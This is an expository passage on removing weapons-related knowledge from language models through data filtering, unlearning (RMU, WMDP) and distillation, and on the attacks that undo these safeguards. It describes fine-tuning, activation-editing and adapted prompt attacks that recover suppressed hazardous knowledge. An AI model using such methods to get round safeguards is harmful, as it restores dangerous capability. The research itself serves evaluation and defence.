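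Similar arguments appear in the debate over open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit such models. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models might just as well make safeguards harder to develop.

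The laboratory trial supports the sceptics on novices using mid-2025 models. It is less relevant to people who have laboratory skills and lack only a particular piece of knowledge. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more than students did, although they also had a less restricted model. Bengio and colleagues say it is unsettled whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. They think the controlled studies and benchmarks available by early 2026 suggest that AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but they want larger studies to confirm this.

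The historical record is also a limited guide, because biological attacks have been rare partly due to their difficulty, and AI might make them easier. In March 2024 Walsh wrote that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI. By 2026, according to CBS News, Anthropic had banned the accounts of people it said had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is evidence of attempted or possible misuse, but it does not show that the model made an attack more likely to succeed.

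### What governments wrote about training data

Governments became involved while this evidence was still thin. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology but did not mention filtering training data. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes the same week, mainly to test advanced models and develop testing methods. According to Walsh, a consortium attached to the American institute had working groups on standards for studies like RAND's and OpenAI's.

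President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. As Mouton and colleagues describe it, companies with the most advanced systems had to test whether these could help produce biological or nuclear weapons and report the findings to the government, though they did not have to publish them. The order did not tell companies what to leave out of their training data, but two of its provisions concerned biological data:

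- The reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as high.
- The order commissioned a study of the risks of training generative models on biological data that the government held or had paid for, especially data on pathogens.

"The WMDP Benchmark," a 2024 paper that introduced a test of proxies for weapons-related knowledge, cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to explain why such tests were needed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

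In 2025 the British and US governments kept their institutes under new names, and neither introduced a rule about training data with the change. In February the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement made official the shift in focus from offensive speech to dangerous knowledge that had begun among researchers. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and included biosecurity and chemical weapons among its priorities.

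The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats training data mainly as something the country needs more of. It calls for large, high-quality scientific datasets, including genetic ones, and encourages open-weight models. It relies on screening synthetic DNA orders and on government evaluation of leading models to reduce biological risk. It does not call for developers to remove hazardous material from their data.

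The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in the same month, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of how companies can address severe risks. Other examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training it to refuse certain requests. A company could therefore follow the code without filtering its training data, if its other measures were adequate.

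On the code's documentation form, companies also describe how they obtained and selected their data and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. Regulators can request this information, but companies do not have to publish it. The code is voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories.

### The international assessment and the UK institute's new role

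In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations, Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities. It seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. They consider filtering difficult because web text comes in many languages and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Filtering a very large corpus is also expensive, filters make mistakes, and removing text can lower the quality of what remains.

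Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. The comparison matches the main result of *Deep Ignorance*, which the international report does not test independently.

The UK institute supplied some of the international report's secretariat. Its researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance* with Oxford and EleutherAI, according to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. One of them, Stephen Casper, also helped write the international report. He said in the announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. No test with a limited amount of retraining can support a claim that strong.

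An institute founded to evaluate other people's models began helping to develop a safeguard when it worked on *Deep Ignorance*. This let it study which training data produce a dangerous ability, which tests of a finished commercial model seldom reveal. It also makes independent tests more important, because the institute now has a stake in a method it might be asked to judge. The institute has published unfavourable results as well, including its work with Maiwald and colleagues on how few resources someone needs to undo the filtering of a protein model.

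## Unlearning weapons knowledge and testing whether it is gone

Filtering training data cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. From 2024, researchers tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from such models by unlearning, originally a technique for protecting privacy.

### Unlearning as a privacy tool

In 2014 the European Union's top court ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results for searches of their names. Google had removed more than 170,000 links by October 2014 and received over a quarter of a million requests by July 2015, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a broader right to have their personal data erased. But erasing a record from a database does not remove what a program has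 already learned from it.

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the problem its name. Cao and Yang were concerned with security as well as privacy. For instance, if an attacker slips false examples into the training data of an intrusion detector, the detector has to forget them before anyone can rely on it again.

They rewrote a learning algorithm so that the finished model depends on its data only through a small number of sums. Suppose a spam filter records that the word "grapefruit" appears in 40 of 1,000 spam messages. To forget one of those 40, the program subtracts one from each count and gets 39 of 999, the same counts it would have had without that message. Columbia University's page on the work describes this as much faster than retraining from scratch.

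Each step in training a large language model changes the weights by an amount that depends on all the steps before it, so nobody can subtract the contribution of one page the way they could subtract a message from the spam filter's sums. The only exact method is to train the model again from scratch without the page. Researchers therefore settled for approximate unlearning, in which they train the existing model a little further. This doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, so somebody has to test for it.

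### The attempt to remove Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich, was the best-known early attempt at unlearning. They were mainly concerned with copyright, though they also mentioned private information and harmful content. They chose Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta that clearly contained knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

They began by training a second copy of the model further on the books. Wherever this "reinforced" copy gave a word a much higher score than the original did, the word was probably specific to Harry Potter. They then calculated what a model ignorant of the books might have predicted:

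generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

The subtraction resembles the one in DExperts, but Eldan and Russinovich used the result as training material. They also replaced names and made-up terms with ordinary ones, then fine-tuned the original model to make the generic predictions. Fine-tuning took about one hour on a single GPU, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for pretraining. *Who's Harry Potter?* said it would "effectively erase" the model's ability to recall the books. Asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the original model answered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the fine-tuned model answered "a talking cat and a dragon".

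Other people soon recovered knowledge of the books from the model. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes fewer than a dozen informal trials in which the model repeatedly mentioned Harry Potter, once crediting the series to Terry Pratchett. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model readily described Harry Potter and Dumbledore when asked in Russian. The fine-tuning text was in English, so it had changed the model's answers to English questions much more than it had changed the knowledge stored in the model.

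Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested the same model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). The unlearning held up well on the original test of how familiar the model seemed with the books. But on other question-and-answer tasks the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and its internal activations held a comparable amount of information about the books. The unlearning had also damaged its knowledge of related subjects. These results might be tolerable for a copyright holder who mainly wants a service to stop reciting a novel, but they are much less so for weapons knowledge, where one question in Russian that recovers the knowledge could matter.

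### The WMDP benchmark

In March 2024 a large group led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published a test of whether models have unlearned weapons knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected that existing tests of dangerous capabilities were private, covered only a few scenarios and gave outside researchers nothing to improve on. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark is public and consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first release had 4,157 questions and introduced an unlearning method called CUT. The figures here come from the revised version, which has 3,668 questions and cites the 2023 executive order, and in which the method is named RMU.

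| Field | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% |
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | 35% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% |

Academics and consultants wrote the questions, which cost more than $200,000 in total, or about $55 each. The writers started from descriptions of how someone might use a model at each stage of an attack, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

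A test that asked for real weapons knowledge would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels. Green covers general science, such as what mitochondria do, and red covers directly dangerous instructions. WMDP's questions cover the yellow level between them, which includes knowledge that leads to, is close to or forms part of the red level. The researchers hoped that a model that lost the yellow level would also lose the red one. For biology and chemistry, two more experts checked each question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the set against American export controls.

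During this process, the team removed 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish and used them to check the proxy. A model scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the choice of yellow-level questions, although each score on the private set has a margin of error of about eight points, and the same project wrote both sets.

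Li and colleagues argued that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the test probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine its facts into a plan. They also replied to sceptics who say that materials and equipment are the real obstacle, writing that automated laboratories may reduce that obstacle and that some knowledge helps people get around it.

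### How RMU works

The team's unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless to later layers, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same.

Before training, the program draws a random direction u, of length 1, and keeps it fixed. It then minimises two terms at once. For tokens t in the forget set, the first term is

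L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

and for tokens in the retain set, the second is

L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_new(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model in training, and M_old(t) is the same layer's activation in an untouched copy. The constant c sets how far along u the hazardous activations should go. The full loss is

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

where α sets how much the retain set counts.

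Take a layer with only two numbers per token, and let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with the activation (1, −1) contributes

(1 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 106

to the loss. For one of its models the team set α to 1,200. With that setting, moving a harmless token's activation by only 0.3 adds 1,200 × 0.3² = 108, slightly more than the penalty for leaving the hazardous token where it was. The model can therefore reduce the loss only by learning to treat the two kinds of text differently.

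CUT, the first version of RMU, pushed the model's activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. When the team analyzed the method, they found that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked by making the activations large. A random vector gave equally good results. RMU therefore disrupts the model's computation with a signal that later layers cannot use, rather than making the model think like a novice.

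The forget set for biology consisted of scientific papers, including those the experts had used to write the questions. The forget set for cybersecurity was text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. A retain set that was too similar tended to teach the model the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

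They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, and the last two columns show results for two of those subjects. Guessing gives about 25% on all these tests.

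| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU lowered WMDP scores to near chance, while general-knowledge scores fell by two points at most. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that removed the most biology knowledge left the model's biology score at 43.8 and lowered its MMLU score by seven points. RMU also preserved knowledge it had not targeted, since Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions stayed at 45.8.

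The last two columns show the loss of harmless knowledge. After unlearning, Zephyr and Yi had no measurable knowledge of introductory virology, which medical students study. This loss has little effect on the overall MMLU score because virology is only one of its 57 subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU removed too much, and blamed the Wikipedia retain set, which gave the model no examples of harmless virology to preserve.

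A score of 31% is also oddly low. O'Brien and colleagues got 46% on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so a model that knew no virology but was good at taking tests could outscore RMU's models. This suggests that RMU disrupted how the models handled anything biological, including their ability to guess sensibly.

To look for surviving knowledge, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of every layer to pick the right answers. These did only slightly better than chance, but research on debiased word embeddings had already shown that information can survive in forms a linear classifier misses. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would defeat the safeguard in Yi. The search succeeded against the original model within 50 steps on both questions they tried, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps,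 or about seven hours. This test covered only two questions, and the search was designed to overcome refusals, which RMU does not rely on.

The team itself suspected that RMU "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. In an experiment described in an appendix, they took a model treated with the first version of the method and fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered. They concluded that the method does not protect open-weight models against retraining.

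### Relearning or recovery

The appendix experiment can't tell whether the knowledge had survived, because fine-tuning on the forget set might have taught the model cybersecurity afresh.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They fine-tuned RMU's models on only ten examples unrelated to the removed subject, and most of the hazardous capability came back, so it must still have been in the weights. They also recovered most of it without fine-tuning, by editing the activations while the model ran. Prompt attacks, which had failed in earlier tests, worked once the team adapted them to unlearned models.

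In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used a different test, which assumes that an attacker already has some of the removed facts and wants the rest. They divided a set of facts into two groups so that knowing the facts in one doesn't help you guess those in the other. Birthdays are a simple example, because knowing that one person was born in May doesn't help you guess when another was born. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. The figures below are invented, except for the bottom right cell, which follows from Deeb and Roger's main result.

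| | Facts used for retraining | Facts held back |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64% | 64% |
| After unlearning | 28% | 28% |
| After retraining, if the knowledge was gone | 95% | 28% |
| After retraining, if it was only hidden | 95% | 56% |

Only the right column can show whether the model has recovered old knowledge rather than relearned it, because the model has just been trained on the answers in the left column. Deeb and Roger found that retraining on the available facts recovered 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning. For the model in this example, which scored 64% before unlearning, that means a score of 56%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model has regained about four fifths of its original lead over chance.

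The design works only if the groups are independent, so for WMDP they used a version with overlapping questions removed. A model might still learn a habit from the first group that helps with the second, such as preferring long answers, but that seems unlikely to explain a recovery this large.

They also found that facts planted by fine-tuning shortly before the test were easier to remove for good than facts the model had picked up in pretraining. This matters because planted facts are convenient and common in unlearning tests. TOFU, a popular benchmark, asks models to forget invented authors, so a method can do well on it and still fail to remove the virology that a model has absorbed from thousands of pages.

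In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues undid the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford reviewed this research in 2026 and concluded that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. In their own tests, an RMU model regained medical knowledge with less retraining than models trained on filtered data needed.

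### The defenders' replies

Li and colleagues had answered most of this before the tests appeared. They had proposed RMU mainly for models that a company runs as a service, where users cannot access the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the service, but the company can apply unlearning after that fine-tuning, just before the model goes into use, so customers cannot then fine-tune the knowledge back in.

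For such services, the reply largely answers the retraining results, including Deeb and Roger's. It does not address the prompts that Łucki and colleagues found to work, though developing some of these attacks required access to the weights. It also narrows the method's usefulness. A company that controls every request can already screen questions and answers with a separate classifier, while RMU leaves open-weight models exposed, and no other safeguard lasts on those models. Li and colleagues still saw a benefit in releasing an open model without the knowledge, because an attacker would at least have to retrain it.

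To address the loss of virology knowledge, they suggested keeping two models. Ordinary users would get the unlearned one, while approved users, such as virologists and security researchers, would get the original after the company verified their identity. These professionals would keep access to the removed knowledge, but medical students would not if they weren't approved, and they are unlikely to be.

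Other researchers tried to make unlearning survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues, some of whom had worked on WMDP, simulated an attacker by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring the knowledge back, then adjusted the original to resist this kind of fine-tuning. They reported that the safeguard held through hundreds of retraining steps. A few months later, Qi and colleagues got past it with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set-up in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A defence trained against simulated attacks works best against similar attacks, but real attackers can choose different settings.

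### Two critical reviews

By the end of 2024, the question had become whether better methods would help or whether people were asking unlearning to do something it could not. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argued the latter in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), written partly for policymakers. They distinguished between removing information from a model's weights and suppressing it in the model's output, and argued that neither reliably achieves the other.

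For example, a developer could retrain a model from scratch without the forum page from the first section, which is removal in the strictest sense, and the model might still learn the grapefruit warning elsewhere or work it out from general facts about how the body breaks down drugs. Even perfectly removing a document does not prevent a particular output, while suppression can prevent the output but leave the information in the model, as it did with Harry Potter. Cooper and colleagues also pointed out that whether an answer does harm depends on what somebody later does with it, which no change to the weights can control. A law that only requires a company to "unlearn" something would not specify whether the company must remove data or suppress outputs.

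Barez and colleagues' main concern in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) is that dangerous abilities can come from combinations of harmless facts. WMDP is based partly on the idea that removing knowledge of a weapon's components removes the ability to make the weapon, but defenders also study the components of a computer attack. If a developer removes only the facts that are dangerous in themselves, the model may still combine the rest, but removing the components too takes that knowledge away from legitimate users, which is roughly what happened with virology under RMU.

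They also suggested that unlearning could interfere with other safeguards. A model that no longer recognises a hazardous subject may also fail to refuse questions about it. RMU's gibberish is a mild version of this problem, since a confused answer is less useful to an honest user than a clear refusal.

Both reviews give strong reasons not to treat a low WMDP score as proof that a model is safe, and not to rely on unlearning as the only defence. Neither shows that unlearning is useless, and it can still make hazardous answers rarer in a service that has other defences.

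### Measuring whether a model has an answer

Work on better methods continued. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, criticised methods that push down the probability of one particular answer, because the probability has to go somewhere and may end up on a confident falsehood. The talking cat is an example. They wanted a model to have no preferred answer at all, and they measured this with a quantity borrowed from physics called free energy:

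E = −T log Σ exp(z / T)

Here z is the score of each possible next word, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a constant. With T = 1 and only three possible words, scores of (5, 1, 1) give an energy of −5.0. If training lowers the right answer's score to −5 and a wrong answer's score rises to 4, the energy is −4.0, which is still low because the model remains confident. Scores of (0, 0, 0), which make all three words equally likely, give −1.1.

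Their method raises the energy on the forget set during training and keeps it low on the retain set. When the model is in use, a program checks the energy of each question and, if the energy is too high, returns a polite refusal instead of gibberish. Across TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark, Yang and colleagues report that the method improves on earlier ones by an average of 25% on models from Meta's Llama family and 33% on Qwen models.

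However, a model could in principle have a high energy and still answer correctly. Subtracting 5 from every score in the first example gives (0, −4, −4), which raises the energy from −5.0 to almost 0 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The energy also comes from the model's output, so it doesn't measure what knowledge a little fine-tuning would restore. And anyone who downloads the model can switch off the refusal program.

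### Distillation from an unlearned model

The most promising defense against retraining came from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues. They first tested whether unlearning fails because its methods are crude. They trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about the best target unlearning could have. The trained model behaved correctly, but a little fine-tuning brought the old ability back, so a model can learn to behave as if it lacks knowledge that it still retains.

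They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of the unlearned one. This process, called distillation, is often used by companies to make smaller copies of large models. The unlearned model (the teacher) still contains the knowledge but suppresses it in its outputs, so the new model (the student) never acquires it. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data.

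Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing, so the team also tried a compromise. They partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then trained this damaged copy to imitate the original. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering needs a decision about every document.

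Most of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting one of two languages or certain kinds of arithmetic, where the line between wanted and unwanted knowledge is much clearer than in biology. The method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, but it came closest to matching perfect filtering on the artificial tasks. The student can also learn any unwanted knowledge that its teacher still reveals. If the teacher still answers questions in Russian and the training text includes Russian, the student may well learn those answers.

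Distillation also removes the main attraction of unlearning, which was that it took very little computation. If the same proportions held for Llama 2 7B, making its unlearning durable would take between 110,000 and 147,000 processor-hours, compared with the one hour Eldan and Russinovich spent unlearning Harry Potter. A developer who has not yet trained the model could use a similar amount of computation to keep the material out from the start.

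## Training language models without hazardous text

A developer who leaves hazardous text out of the training corpus doesn't have to make the model unlearn it later, but must find that text among hundreds of millions of documents. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, while other open studies of filtering for safety had used models with fewer than 2 billion. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusal training and input filters.

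### A blocklist and a classifier

The filter had two stages. The team built a blocklist by having a large language model read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and list scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in the hazardous ones, which left 6,178 terms. A published sample includes "coronaviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

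A document went to the second stage only if it contained at least two of these terms. This rule is less strict than C4's, which required only one word. About 92% of documents passed without further checks.

The team trained the second stage, a classifier, on 198,184 examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content elsewhere on the web. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a document passed only if every part of it received a very low hazard score.

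The pretraining corpus held 410 million documents. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as many computing operations as training one model. The proportion was higher in hardware time, at 2,880 processor-hours for the filtering run (80 processors for a day and a half) and about 15,600 for training a model. But a developer needs to filter a corpus only once, no matter how many models it trains.

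The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. For the main comparison, they removed every document that the blocklist flagged from the first phase, which was 8.4% of the documents. In the second phase, the "strong" filter also removed every flagged document, while the "weak" filter kept those that the classifier classified as harmless. The team repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

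### How many harmless documents the filter removed

On a labelled test set, the blocklist alone had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. Suppose that 2 million of 400 million documents are true targets. The filter's results would then be:

- targets caught: 0.98 × 2,000,000 = 1,960,000
- documents flagged: 1,960,000 / 0.44 ≈ 4,450,000
- harmless documents lost: 4,450,000 − 1,960,000 ≈ 2,490,000
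- targets left in: 2,000,000 − 1,960,000 = 40,000

The real blocklist removed far more than this. It flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents, which would be about 34 million out of 400 million. If only 1.96 million of those were targets, its precision was about 6%.

Precision is lower in the hypothetical corpus because targets make up only 0.5% of it, compared with 36% of the test set. The test set was also unusual because about a quarter of it was web pages that the team had chosen because the blocklist flagged them. The classifier's results provide a rough check on the real precision. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the blocklist had flagged.

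O'Brien and colleagues regard the filter's accuracy as an engineering problem and think others can improve it. A developer who wants to know how much harmless science a filter will discard needs to measure the filter's precision on a random sample of the actual corpus.

### What the filtered models knew

To limit guessing on WMDP's multiple-choice test, the team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the options never appear together. A program puts each option after the question in turn and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The table gives results for both versions and the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language. Guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP.

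| Filter | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance only when the options were hidden. In the ordinary format they scored nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because they used remaining clues or permitted biology to rule out wrong answers. To check whether the filtered models lacked practice with multiple-choice questions, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Both scores rose by about two points, so lack of practice does not explain the difference between the two models.

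Even the unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance with the answer options hidden, because the team had trained their models just long enough to pass 50% on the full WMDP biology test and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. The results therefore show that filtering can stop a fairly weak model from learning this material, but not how it would work on a strong one.

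### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on WMDP's biology forget set of 24,453 papers. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. By their count, no earlier study of safeguards against dual-use biology had attacked a model of at least a billion parameters for more than 3,000 steps, and most defences had failed within a few hundred steps.

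The filtered models were much more robust than models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of unwanted material. The difference was clearest after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, which had only hidden the knowledge, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

One attack did raise the filtered models' scores. When the researchers altered a model's activations as it read a question, it did surprisingly well on multiple choice. The attack failed when the answer options were hidden, so the researchers suspect that it brought out a general skill at multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

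The team concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good text to be harder to get than compute, and estimate that collecting it might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This is plausible but untested, since nobody knows how good the text has to be.

The researchers also trained a filtered model on false biology, hoping this would make it harder to teach the model correct biology later. They used a language model to rewrite the papers with errors. One version had errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert, and another was close to nonsense. This training slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions, but scores on other tests were more likely to rise than fall. Because false papers cannot teach correct facts, the researchers think the models became more attuned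 to the subject and better at exploiting clues in the questions.

### Why biology and not toxicity

These results were hard to reconcile with *Safety Pretraining*, whose filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore attacked two of its 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and one trained on unfiltered data. They retrained each model on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 250 new requests. The filtered model resisted this attack only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more vulnerable when the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying.

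Their explanation is that tendencies differ from precise knowledge. A model can assemble an insult or a compliant answer from ordinary language that no filter would remove. But if the few papers containing a fact about a particular viral protein are missing from the training data, an attacker has to teach the model that fact.

The explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments differed in more than the kind of text removed. The biology models were four times as large and had no chat training, and one set of tests measured correct answers while the other measured willingness to help. A stricter test would be to filter each kind of text from a separate copy of the same corpus and attack the resulting models in the same way.

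### A third less, or three points less

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their experiment a week after *Deep Ignorance*. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% "relative compared to random baseline performance", while the models kept their useful abilities.

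In raw terms, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of the score above chance, which is evidently 25% here:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Reporting the drop as a share of the unfiltered model's score above chance is sensible, because random guessing yields 25%. It also turns a small change into a large percentage, which grows as the unfiltered model's score gets closer to chance. If that model had scored 28%, the same 2.9-point drop would have counted as a 97% reduction.

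The measured effect of filtering also depends on the form of the test. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions and all of it when the options were hidden. Chen and colleagues found that filtering did not lower their model's performance on MMLU, code or prose. This supports the view that filtering need not damage other abilities, but their model kept about two thirds of its above-chance score on hazardous questions.

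### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Knowledge survives a document filter partly because models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases quoted on English pages. A document filter can remove such fragments only by discarding all the harmless text around them. In January 2026 they proposed filtering individual tokens, using medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep.

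The two methods tested were loss masking and removal. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also excludes them from the training loss, but replaces them in the input with a placeholder.

The researchers first had to decide which tokens were medical, which requires context because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as one for references to health. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations. Labelling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both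 sides of a token. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89.

They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally badly

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. A 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

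The 7,000 figure is imprecise because it seems to come from extending the trend line well below the smallest model in the series. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows with the size of the model, so computing grows roughly with the square of the size, and the smallest model would have used about 1/870 of the computing of the largest. The ranking of the methods does not depend on this extrapolation. When the researchers varied how much text they removed from the training data of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of ability in medicine.

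Other tests gave similar results. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but not measurably worse in other subjects. Another language model judged their answers to common health questions correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One model answered, for example, that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

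Bad labels are the method's main weakness. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but it also makes the model worse at everything.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may answer a medical question with confident nonsense, so its developer would still want it to refuse. There was reason to doubt that such a model could learn to refuse, so Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline health questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

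The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused general questions hardly more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model distinguished poorly between the two kinds of question, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions. Refusal training therefore still works on filtered knowledge, but only token removal, of the three methods, improved it.

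Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing is easy when a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to refuse, because a model has also seen the words of an insult in harmless sentences. As a check, they tested whether the models' activations could separate neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, so a developer probably could not train them to refuse one medical subject and discuss another.

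### Storing the unwanted knowledge in one place

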